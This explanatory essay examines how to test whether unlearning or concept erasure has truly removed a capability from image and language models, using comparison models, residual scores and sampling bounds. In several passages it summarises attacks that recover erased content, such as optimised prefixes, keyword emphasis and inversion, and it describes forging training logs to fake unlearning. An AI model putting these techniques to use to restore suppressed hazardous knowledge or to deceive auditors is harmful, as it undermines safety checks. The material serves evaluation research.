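# When a model can still reconstruct a supplied example: how to judge whether a capability has been removed

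## Four meanings of "removed"

Concept erasure means editing an image-generating model so that it stops producing a chosen object, style or person. Unlearning is the broader term for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Developers use these techniques to target private data, copyrighted characters, sexual images and instructions for weapons, mostly because training a new model without that material costs too much. The *original model* is the model before the change, and the *erased model* is the model after it. Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful change. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the inconsistency in how researchers test their methods to their differing definitions.

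Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, studied copies of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, that had been edited so that a request for a church no longer produces one. They took photographs of churches, worked out a starting point from which the edited model might reproduce each one, and ran the model from there. The resulting images were close to the originals, and they conclude that the editing never truly erased the concept. A sceptic can reply that the tester had the photograph all along, and that a photocopier would have passed the same test. The two sides may mean different things by "removed", but choosing between them also requires knowing how much of the church came from the model and how much came from the test.

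### How the models work and what an edit changes

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by cleaning up noise. It starts from a *seed*, an array of random numbers with 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries in the version that Rusanovsky and colleagues used. A neural network, the denoiser, takes in the array together with the text prompt and estimates which part of the array is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate and repeats the step, often fifty times or so. A separate network, the decoder, then expands the cleaned array into a full picture. The denoiser acquires its skill in training, from encoded pictures that the developers have mixed with a known amount of noise:

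zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the encoded picture, ε is the noise, and αₜ shrinks towards zero as the step number t grows, so zₜ is almost pure noise at the last step. The network receives zₜ and learns to predict ε. When the model generates a picture, the prompt steers every step towards pictures that fit the words, and the seed determines which of those pictures comes out. In a deterministic version of the procedure, the same seed and prompt always give the same picture. Diffusion inversion runs this version backwards, from a picture to a seed that reproduces it.

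A language model works on text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the program picks one, appends it and repeats. Those probabilities depend on the prompt and on the *weights*, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one use to the next, so a fact in the answer can come from either. Between input and output, both kinds of model compute layers of intermediate numbers called *activations*. These change with every input and combine information from the input with information from the weights.

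Edits change the model's weights, in places that vary by method. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods, including UCE, which uses a direct formula to rewrite the weights through which the prompt affects the picture. ESD-x retrains those same weights, and ESD-u retrains the denoiser more widely. The task-vector method first trains the model to draw more of the concept, measures how the weights changed, and then changes them in the opposite direction. An edit might interfere with the prompt's guidance, so that the word "church" no longer leads to churches although the denoiser could still draw one. Lu and colleagues call this guidance-based avoidance. An edit might instead make churches improbable whatever the prompt, which they call destruction-based removal. Based on more than 100,000 generated images across thirteen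 concepts, they judge that most existing methods steer away from the concept and leave the underlying representation in place.

Work on language models has taken a similar path. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) make small updates to the weights that lower the probability of text about the unwanted concept. The weights contain no separate entry for the concept that could be deleted like a row from a database. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish *removal*, which typically means retraining without the data, from *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely and can be done by filtering around the model without changing its weights. They observe that most unlearning methods for generative models are suppression. A developer who announces that something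 "has been removed" could mean either.

### Behaviour, knowledge and capability

Behaviour is what a model does on a stated set of inputs. Knowledge here means what its weights hold. Behaviour can change while knowledge stays the same. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model from Meta, for a famous quotation, then repeated the request with an instruction not to give one. The model declined, although its weights had not changed. When the researchers added a few odd-looking tokens found by an automated search, the model produced the quotation despite the instruction. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that a model that no longer outputs the forgotten answer may still assign it a high probability. Most of the field's tests nonetheless measure behaviour.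 According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), current evaluations rely on proxy measures and do not verify that the internal representations are gone.

Capability is harder to define, because what a model can do depends on the help it gets. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a workable definition based on a range of queries, a range of prompts to put them in, and a scoring rule. A capability is present if the average score stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It is *latent* if prompting or directly adjusting the activations can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need further training to acquire it.

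That leaves open which prompts belong in the range, and the choice can determine whether a capability counts as removed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, proposes measuring performance on a task with nothing supplied ("natural capability") and again with the task's prerequisites correctly supplied ("intrinsic capability"). A model could fail one measurement and pass the other, so the claim that a model has lost a capability is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the effort.

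### The definitions

There are at least four ways to finish it. Each has the form "removed if no attempt of a certain kind succeeds".

- *Generation from scratch.* The content counts as removed if no ordinary request for it succeeds, when the request comes with no example and no relevant facts. The tester supplies the name of the thing and, for an image model, a random seed. Everything that makes a church look like a church has to come from the model.
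- *Reconstruction from examples.* The content counts as removed if no attempt to make the model reproduce a supplied example succeeds. The tester supplies the finished article, or a seed computed from it. The model needs to add only a faithful passage from that input to the output.
- *In-context rederivation.* The content counts as removed if no prompt containing related facts, definitions or examples succeeds in getting the model to work it out. The tester supplies the pieces. The model must add the inference, along with any background knowledge the inference calls on.
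- *Linear decodability.* The content counts as removed if no linear classifier succeeds in reading it from the activations. Such a classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The tester supplies the inputs, the correct labels and the classifier's training. The model need not output anything; its activations only have to fall on different sides of a flat boundary.

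"No attempt" needs bounds in every case, or nothing would qualify. Given enough random seeds, almost any image model will, in principle, produce a church. A usable claim specifies in advance which inputs are allowed, how many tries the tester gets and what score counts as success. Rusanovsky and colleagues include such a bound in their account of forgetting, which requires that the model can no longer produce images of the concept "with a reasonable likelihood".

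### One animal, tested four ways

Suppose a model handles both text and pictures, and a developer edits it to remove the okapi, a forest relative of the giraffe with a dark brown coat and white stripes on its legs.

A tester asks an image model for a photograph of an okapi a thousand times, with a different random seed each time, and gets brown horses and a few antelopes. She then computes a seed from a photograph of an okapi in a zoo, and when she runs the model from that seed, it reproduces the animal, including its stripes. The okapi counts as removed if the standard is generation from scratch, but not if the standard is reconstruction.

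Next she tells the model in a prompt that the okapi belongs to the giraffe family, and asks whether it has cloven hooves and chews the cud. The model answers yes to both, because its weights still hold those facts about giraffes. When she asks about the okapi's natural habitat, it answers open grassland, which is right for most giraffes but wrong for okapis. Judged by in-context rederivation, the model's knowledge of the okapi's habitat has been removed, but its knowledge of the anatomy has not.

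To test linear decodability, she uses the habitat again. She records the activations while the model processes sentences that name an animal but give no other information about it. She trains a linear classifier on several hundred other mammals to tell forest dwellers from grassland dwellers, then applies it to fifty sentences about okapis. It does no better than chance, so by this standard too the habitat has been removed. If she had used photographs and trained the classifier to tell okapis from zebras, it would almost certainly have succeeded, because the okapi's brown coat is visible in the picture. A claim about decodability must therefore specify the information and the input as well as the model.

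Given these results, the developer could truthfully say the okapi has been removed, and a critic could truthfully deny it.

### Which results imply others

If a bare request succeeds, a test that allows extra facts can succeed too, because the tester can leave the facts out. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that content removed by the standard of in-context rederivation is also removed by the standard of generation from scratch, provided that the bare request is among the permitted prompts. This holds for the best permitted prompt, but a particular long prompt may well distract the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* separately measures how much false prerequisites lower performance.

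The converse fails, because a model can fully meet the data-removal definition and still fail the in-context one. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a toy example. Let a cat be anything with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who removes the concept of a tiger, however perfectly, has to leave "big" and "striped" in place or damage the concept of a zebra. Anyone can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. The argument applies even to a model that never trained on tigers, and no unlearning method could remove the concept more completely than that. How well real models make this inference has to be tested.

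Generation and reconstruction don't imply each other when the examples come from outside the model. If a tester supplies a picture of a church that the model itself drew, the seed it came from will reproduce it. But a model that can draw churches may still fail to reconstruct a real photograph of one. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested an older kind of image generator, which turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass and had been trained on photographs of churches. The paper's method reproduced the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, but when given real photographs, it left out large human figures and the lines of a fence. In the Stable Diffusion case, the model could reconstruct examples but not generate them on request.

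Linear decodability is tied to the other meanings of "removed" mainly in one narrow case, when a language model answers with a single token. The model normally scores possible next tokens by applying a linear function to its last layer of activations, so if it reliably answers a question with one token, a linear classifier can read the answer from that layer on the same inputs. Making the information linearly undecodable at every layer therefore removes the one-token answer too. This guarantee does not extend much further. Whether a picture contains a church is not a linear function of its pixel values, and an answer spread over a paragraph may have no single place where a linear classifier could find it. Decodability also does not guarantee that the model can produce the answer, because information can be readable from the activations without affecting any output.

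The tests also differ in which outcome is informative about the weights. If a model generates the content from scratch, that is strong evidence that the weights hold it, because hardly anything else could have supplied it. Failure is only weak evidence that they don't, as the refused quotation showed. In a reconstruction test, success is harder to interpret than failure, because the model may be returning the tester's own photograph.

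### Counting what the tester supplied

Comparing how much information the request and the seed can hold helps show how far that suspicion extends. A token from a vocabulary of some tens of thousands carries at most 15 or 16 bits, so a five-token request for a church carries at most about 80. The seed in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers, and so does the encoded picture, the cleaned array that goes to the decoder. At a modest eight bits per number, the seed can hold 131,072 bits, more than 1,600 times as many as the request. A tester who computes a seed from a photograph can, in principle, supply the whole encoded photograph in another form. The remaining step is to expand it into pixels, which the decoder does, and the edits described above don't change the decoder.

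Ordinary generation uses a seed of the same size, but that seed is drawn at random and contains no information about any particular church. A seed computed from a photograph of a church may contain nearly all of the information in the photograph. Any estimate of how much information the seed supplies therefore has to consider where its numbers came from as well as how many there are.

Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church photograph into small patches, shuffled them, used inversion to compute a seed for the scrambled picture, regenerated it with a model edited to forget churches, and put the patches back in order. A classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but a looser measure of how well the picture matched the caption "church" fell by only 10 per cent. The regenerated scrambled picture scored 15 decibels on a standard scale of pixel accuracy, on which they count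 25 and above as high quality. They take the low score as a sign that inversion is not too powerful for this purpose, which is a fair but limited conclusion from one image. The result also suggests that inversion can carry a good part of a picture through the model even when the picture resembles nothing the model would ordinarily draw.

Schwarzschild and colleagues had already used this kind of accounting to define memorisation of text. They find the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given passage exactly, then divide the length of the passage by the length of the prompt. They count the passage as memorised only if the ratio is above one, meaning that the passage is longer than the prompt. They set this condition because a model that is good at repeating will repeat any string contained in its prompt, whether or not it has memorised it. If the rule is applied loosely to images,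 a full seed scores 16,384 divided by 16,384, which is exactly one and does not pass.

Even a prompt that looks like gibberish may supply answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined an attack that puts 100 specially optimised tokens in front of each question in a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. With that prefix, an erased model got nearly 55 per cent right. Recording the correct choice among four options takes two bits, so recording the answers to 55 per cent of roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. At 15 bits a token, the prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough for every answer the attack recovered.

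A prefix with enough capacity to hold the answers does not necessarily contain them, and the attackers had optimised theirs on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to put answers into a prefix deliberately. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test until it overfitted, optimised a prefix against that copy using seven questions, and then used the prefix with the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. Some of the gain may come from handling the multiple-choice format better, but the experiment makes it hard to assume that a prompt only uncovers what the weights already held.

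They recommend that evaluators inject as little information as possible and state an "injection budget" for each test. The budget limits how much of the result can come from the tester. To measure how much actually did, evaluators need to run a *never-trained model*, one that never had the chance to learn the material, on the same seed or prompt.

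## Choosing a comparison model that never had the capability

A *recovery rate* is the share of test cases in which the removed content reappears. Many papers call it the attack success rate. A recovery rate of 70 per cent does not by itself show that the removal failed, because a model that never learned the content might also reach 70 per cent on the same test. In that case, the figure reflects the test and whatever else the model knows.

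In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) took a small classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes and used several methods to make it forget one of them. They then tried *relearning*, which means training an erased model further to bring the removed capability back. They gave each model five pictures from the forgotten class and counted the training passes it needed to recognise 90 per cent of new pictures from that class. One method, SSD, had reduced recognition of the class to zero, yet the model reached the 90 per cent threshold in all three runs. Seven of ten classifiers trained from scratch without the class also reached it, so the SSD result is not strong evidence that the model had retained the class.

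The SSD models needed 25 to 35 passes, while the never-trained models needed 44 to 48. The SSD models also stayed much more accurate on the other nine classes. Judging by the difference in speed, SSD probably did leave something behind, which the recovery rate would not have revealed.

### Four models to compare with

The easiest comparison model to obtain is the original, which the developer already has. It shows whether the test can detect the capability when it is present. If the original model scores only 20 per cent, a score of 15 per cent after the edit means very little. The comparison also shows how much the edit changed the score, but not whether the edit removed the capability or just broke the model. UNSIR, another method that Yong and colleagues tested, also cut recognition of the forgotten class to zero, which would look like a complete success to someone who checked only that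 class, but it reduced accuracy on the other nine classes from 98 to 28 per cent.

The closest thing to a fair comparison is a model retrained with the same architecture, training procedure and data as the original, minus the material in question. Its score reflects everything a model can get from the test itself or work out from the rest of its training. This requires a second full training run, which hardly anyone except the developer could afford for a large language model. A single retrained model can also mislead, because two runs on identical data end with different weights, so Yong and colleagues trained ten and used the spread among them as the reference. They checked the spread with one more retrained model, which showed no detectable difference on five of their six measures and gave an inconclusive result on the sixth.

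Retraining requires a list of the material to leave out. When nobody can draw up that list, a developer can filter the training data automatically and pretrain a model on what passes. *Deep Ignorance* did this with material relevant to biological weapons. Documents that the filter wrongly lets through raise the comparison model's score and make the erasure look more complete than it is. A filter that is too broad also removes ordinary virology, so the comparison model scores too low and the erased model appears to have kept dangerous knowledge when it has only kept the virology.

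A randomly initialised model has the same architecture as the erased model but no training. It takes almost no compute to create, and it isolates what the architecture and the test contribute. If this network reproduces a supplied photograph, the photograph came from the test. But it is a very weak comparison for anything else. A model trained on everything except churches has still learned about towers, arched windows and stone walls from other buildings, and an erased model may outperform the random one simply because it has learned about these features too.

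The tester has to give the comparison model the same test as the erased model, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. This is harder when the test includes a search, such as optimising a prompt. Reusing the prompt that worked on the erased model measures how much that prompt supplies by itself. But a prompt tuned to one model often works badly on another, so the comparison model may fail for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. Repeating the whole search on the comparison model is fairer, and a careful tester would report both results.

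### Exact and approximate unlearning

The idea of comparing with a retrained model comes from privacy law, which in some places lets people withdraw their data after a company has trained on it. Write D for the training data, S for the part to forget (the *forget set*), and D \ S for what is left. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D \ S) is a model retrained without the forget set. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model and returns the erased one. Unlearning is *exact* if

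distribution of U(A(D), S, D) = distribution of A(D \ S)

The definition compares distributions because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so training could produce many different models on each side. The condition is very strong because, if it holds, any test, including one nobody has invented yet, will succeed exactly as often on erased models as on retrained ones.

The simplest way to meet this standard is to retrain the model without the withdrawn example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant called SISA that needs less computation. It splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines their outputs. When someone withdraws an example, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, though even that can take too much computation.

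*Approximate* unlearning relaxes the equality. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard version, which uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two sides exchanged. R could be the set of all models that answer some question correctly. Suppose half of all retrained models do so, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Then between about 44 and 56 per cent of erased models must do so as well. With both numbers at zero, the definition is exact unlearning again.

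Many approximate methods change the weights directly and offer no such bound. Amnesiac unlearning records the weight updates that each batch of data caused during training and later subtracts the unwanted ones. In the experiment by Yong and colleagues, its outputs looked excellent, with no recognition of the forgotten class and 98 per cent accuracy on the rest. They then compared its activations on pictures of the forgotten class with those of retrained models, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. Retrained models scored about 0.80 against each other, the original model scored 0.58 against them, and the Amnesiac model scored 0.09. By this measure, the edit had moved the model further from a retrained one than it was at the start. That rules out anything like exact unlearning, but it doesn't show that the model retains information about the class, and only the Amnesiac models never relearned it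 within the researchers' limit.

Under this definition, a retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set correctly, because it has learned enough from similar data. As Triantafillou and colleagues point out, exact unlearning removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. If a developer deletes twenty okapi photographs out of five thousand, the retrained model will draw okapis about as well as before, and so should the model that has undergone erasure. The researchers propose calling this *untraining* and keeping "unlearning" for the case where the reference model has trained on no example of the concept. Untraining is enough for a person who withdraws a photograph, but a developer who claims that a model can no longer draw okapis needs to compare it with a never-trained model, meaning one trained on none of the five thousand photographs.

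### Why the weights cannot prove which data went in

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm a developer's claim that a model never trained on the material by inspecting its weights. At each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have almost the same average, so another batch without the withdrawn example may lead to practically the same weights as one that contains it. If the developer replaces every batch containing the example in the training log, the log describes a run that never used the example but ended at practically the same model. The model then counts as both trained and not trained on the example, and a dishonest developer can claim to have "unlearned" it without changing the weights.

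They tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To replace a training step that had used the target image, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update came closest to the real one. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step produced weights within about a millionth of the recorded ones. When they searched only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error was still below one ten-thousandth.

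Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that errors of this size are too large to pass as rounding error. Rerunning a training step on different hardware produces some discrepancy, because computers round their sums and the order of addition varies. But existing forgeries often produce discrepancies several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who knows how large rounding error normally is would catch them. They also suspect that finding a perfect forgery made of valid images is computationally infeasible.

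This is a good answer for a verifier who has the complete log, with the intermediate weights and every batch, but it is of little use to someone who has only the finished model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can at best prove that it ran a particular procedure. Later work such as *zkUnlearner* (2025) pursues this kind of proof. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that it carried out a computation without revealing the data, and adds defences against the known kinds of forgery.

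The argument is about a model's training history, so a claim about its capability can still hold. If the same weights could have come from data without the example, then the example left nothing in them for a test to find. The digit experiment also replaced images with others of the same kind, and it would probably be much harder to imitate the effect of a whole subject using documents about other subjects. The practical difficulty for removal tests is the comparison model itself, because an outside tester who borrows a "never-trained" model from the developer is relying on the developer's records of its training data.

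### A residual score

With a comparison model in hand, the tester can report how much of the original advantage is left:

residual = (erased − never-trained) / (original − never-trained)

All three terms are scores on the same test. A residual of 0 means that the erased model does no better than a model that never had the material, and 1 means that the edit did not change the score. Triantafillou and colleagues set out a common definition of memorisation as the chance that a model gets an example right if it trained on that example, minus the chance if it did not. The denominator has the same form.

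In an invented example, the original model answers 90 per cent of the questions, the erased model 60 per cent and the never-trained model 55 per cent. The residual is (60 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 5/35, so about 14 per cent of the gap remains. Compared with the original alone, the erased model would appear to have kept two thirds of its score.

The 14 per cent figure is uncertain. If each model answered a separate set of 200 questions, the five-point difference could be off by roughly ten points either way by chance alone, so the residual could be anywhere from about −13 to 42 per cent. Using more questions, and the same ones for every model, reduces this uncertainty. The figure also depends on which retrained model is used. If several runs scored between 52 and 58 per cent, the residual would range from 21 down to 6 per cent.

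The score is unreliable when the original and never-trained models do about equally well, either because the test supplies so much information that every model passes or because it is so hard that every model fails. The denominator is then close to zero, so a difference of a point or two can change the score enormously. The tester should leave the score out and report that the test can't measure removal.

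If the erased model in the example scored 25 per cent, the residual would be −86 per cent. A negative residual means that the edit either damaged the model or taught it to avoid the subject, not that it removed more than the whole capability. A better prompt may overcome the avoidance. The score also assumes that the never-trained model differs from the original only in the missing material. If it is smaller or had less training overall, that difference affects both the numerator and the denominator.

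Even a residual of zero does not show how capable the erased model is. In the invented example, a model that never saw the material still scores 55 per cent.

### When the data go and the capability stays

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, met this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026 with a promise to publish the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company expanded its later training. It traced the skill to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. For the open release, it removed the security text and tasks and kept the general coding tasks.

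Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

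The released model scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed the security material from the additional training. The most likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw mostly requires reading code closely, tracking how a program uses its memory, and trying again when something fails, all of which a model learns from ordinary programming. The earlier argument by Shumailov and colleagues about tigers and zebras also applies, since the parts of the skill have legitimate uses and remain in the training data.

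However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started from K3's weights and inherited whatever security knowledge K3 had. Better general skills may have let it make more use of that knowledge. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained without security material from the start.

It is better to treat the uncut version as the original and the released model as an imperfect stand-in for one retrained without the security data. If Moonshot had kept those data in and later unlearned them perfectly, it could then have expected a score of around 81 per cent, since removing them by whatever method lowers the score by 9.5 points. Using K3 as the never-trained model gives a residual of (81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3), or 83 per cent, but that figure mixes two differences because K3 also went without all the extra general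 training.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar exclusion of collections of exploits, malware source code and attackers' working methods. The model was also trained to refuse harmful requests. Based on 50 hacking challenges from an outside vendor, the report rates the model's offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded". Without a version trained on the excluded material, there is no way to tell how much the exclusion limited that ability.

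For some capabilities, a never-trained model may not be well defined. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a model can learn from so many kinds of images that no particular subset of the data is responsible for it. Exploit writing may be partly like that. A developer building a never-trained comparison would have to decide whether to exclude ordinary debugging from the training data, and a model that had never seen any debugging would be a poor programmer.

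## Testing whether the model produces the content unaided

The weakest removal claim is that ordinary requests no longer produce the content. Testers check this by writing requests like those users would make, sampling many outputs, running a detector on them, and confirming that the model still has its other abilities. Each of these steps can make the removal look more or less complete than it is.

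### Choosing the requests

The tester should use requests that the original model can fulfil. To ensure this, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) used ChatGPT to write many prompts for each concept and kept only those for which the original model drew the concept in all five trial images. It then picked 200 of these prompts per concept at random, along with 200 ordinary captions to check general ability.

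Testing a model only with a concept's name can miss content that it still produces from a description. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including everyday objects, celebrities and logos. They requested each concept by name and then described it without naming it, for example describing a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail that is eager for a walk. They generated 30 images per prompt and used a classifier to look for the concept. In models edited with MACE, a method that redirects the concept's name to something unrelated, objects appeared in 1.4 per cent of images when the prompt named them and in 29.5 per cent when it gave a long description.

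The original model drew the described object in only 76.8 per cent of images, so the rate after MACE was about 38 per cent of the original. For celebrities the comparison is nearly useless, because the original model drew the right person from a long description in only 7.5 per cent of images. The choice of request can also change which method looks best. UCE did much worse than MACE on names, with objects appearing in 17.4 per cent of images, but it did slightly better on long descriptions, where they appeared in 26.2 per cent.

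A description may supply part of the content. The description of the dog reveals little about a dog's appearance, but a prompt for the Converse logo mentions black canvas high-tops with a star in a circle, which comes close to telling the model what to draw. Success on that prompt is partly in-context rederivation, and a tester should report it separately. Wei and colleagues had no model that was never trained on the content, so they could not show how often a description alone is enough.

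They also measured damage to other concepts. Models edited with MACE drew randomly chosen other objects in 91.6 per cent of images, close to the original model's 94.4 per cent, but drew objects similar to the erased one in only 79.4 per cent. For example, erasing bicycles made the model worse at drawing motorbikes. A tester who checks only objects unlike the erased one will miss most of this damage.

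### Detector errors

Let p be the true share of outputs that contain the content, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

observed rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If the false-positive rate f is 1 per cent, a thousand clean images produce about ten false alarms, which someone can inspect by hand. Misses are harder to correct because nobody looks at the images the detector didn't flag. Even after the false alarms are removed, a detector that catches 60 per cent of churches will give a rate of 0.3 per cent when the true rate is 0.5 per cent.

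The tester has to estimate s on images like those the erased model makes, because these may show the content poorly or only in part, and error rates measured on clear pictures may not apply to them. Wei and colleagues compared three detectors on four kinds of object. The detectors' reported accuracy was at least 96.5 per cent on images from the original model, but averaged 68, 51 and 37 per cent on images from three erased models.

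Scores for text also depend on the judge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the same written answers with three automatic judges, which marked 70, 72 and 62 per cent of the original model's answers as correct. All three ranked the twelve unlearning methods in almost the same order, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

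### What zero in a thousand proves

Suppose the detector is perfect and finds nothing in n outputs. If the true rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded from 2.996. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. For zero cases in 1,000 outputs, the bound is 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases in a million similar requests. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean outputs. With the detector that catches 60 per cent of cases, the bound for 1,000 clean outputs rises to 0.5 per cent.

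When the count isn't zero, the tester can use an exact binomial bound, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes. One case in 1,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.47 per cent.

Test images can easily fail to be independent. A tester might produce a thousand images by running ten prompts with a hundred seeds each. If leakage depends mainly on the wording, that is closer to ten observations than to a thousand, and for n = 10 the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 per cent. About a quarter of the wordings users might choose could leak every time, and the test could still have found no leaks. A thousand different wordings with one image each would be much better evidence and take the same amount of computing.

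The bound also applies only to requests sampled in the same way as those in the test. Testing a thousand polite English requests doesn't establish how often the model would produce the content in Turkish, or for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, a user who makes 200 independent attempts has a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### One answer or many

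Many evaluations of language models use *greedy decoding*, in which the program always picks the most probable next token, so each question gets only one answer. In ordinary conversations, the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The model could therefore produce the forgotten answer in a tenth of those conversations even if it doesn't appear under greedy decoding. Once the program picks the first token of that answer, the rest may follow with high probability.

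Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter. The edit seemed successful under greedy decoding, but when they sampled answers repeatedly, the upper bound on the chance of a leak exceeded 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. Because these are upper bounds rather than measured rates, the 38 per cent figure may partly reflect the number of samples. The bounds also apply only to the exact prompts tested.

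*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated how much the most revealing of k answers would give away. One of its tests was TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then make it unlearn some of them. Because the authors are invented, researchers can also easily make a model that has never seen the ones to be unlearned, by leaving them out of its training data.

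| Model | Score with 1 answer | Score with 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Edited with NPO | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Never-trained | 0.17 | 0.62 |

NPO is a common unlearning method that trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as examples of what to avoid. Its raw score rose from 0.21 with one answer to 0.75 with 128, but the never-trained model's score rose almost as steeply, presumably because 128 plausible guesses about an author's subject or profession will often include the right one. NPO's residual score rose from 31 per cent to 47 per cent. Repeated sampling therefore revealed more retained knowledge, but much less than the raw score suggests.

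Sampling settings also affect how much leakage a test finds. The top-p setting limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more sampled answers when top-p was 0.2, but rose sharply when it was 1.0. A test should use the loosest settings that users can choose.

### Multiple choice and free answers

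Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the prompt includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) argues that a model trained to give decoy answers may fail an open question and still pick the right option, because the old association remains alongside the new ones. Multiple-choice scoring can also exaggerate how well an attack recovers erased knowledge. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that used an optimised prefix, and the erased model scored 53.9 per cent when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write its answer out.

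Fan and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, models edited with NPO and with RMU, a method that scrambles the activations for the unwanted subject, scored 28 and 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the models answered freely, 2 per cent of the NPO model's answers and 16 per cent of the RMU model's contained the right information. Some of the NPO model's low score reflects damage to the model rather than more thorough removal. In a sample answer it only repeated a meaningless fragment, and it did much worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems. The two were about level on general multiple-choice tests, so a check of other abilities needs free answers as well.

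Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer, to four-option multiple-choice questions. An NPO model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. The model had scored near chance with only the original four options, which hid its strong tendency to avoid all of them.

### Stressing words already in the question

Small changes in wording can bring answers back. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) deleted each word of a question in turn and measured how much the original model's probability of the correct answer fell, to find the words the answer most depended on. They then gave the erased model the same question with a short instruction to focus on some of those words, using greedy decoding.

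Averaged over six unlearning methods, keyword emphasis recovered 30.7 per cent of the forgotten answers about the Harry Potter books, 51.2 per cent of those about BBC news articles and 54.4 per cent of those about hazardous biology. Sampling repeated answers to the unchanged question recovered 15.3, 33.8 and 31.3 per cent, respectively. Results varied widely between unlearning methods. On the news questions, keyword emphasis recovered 9.5 per cent of the answers after RMU and 83.3 per cent after the task-vector method.

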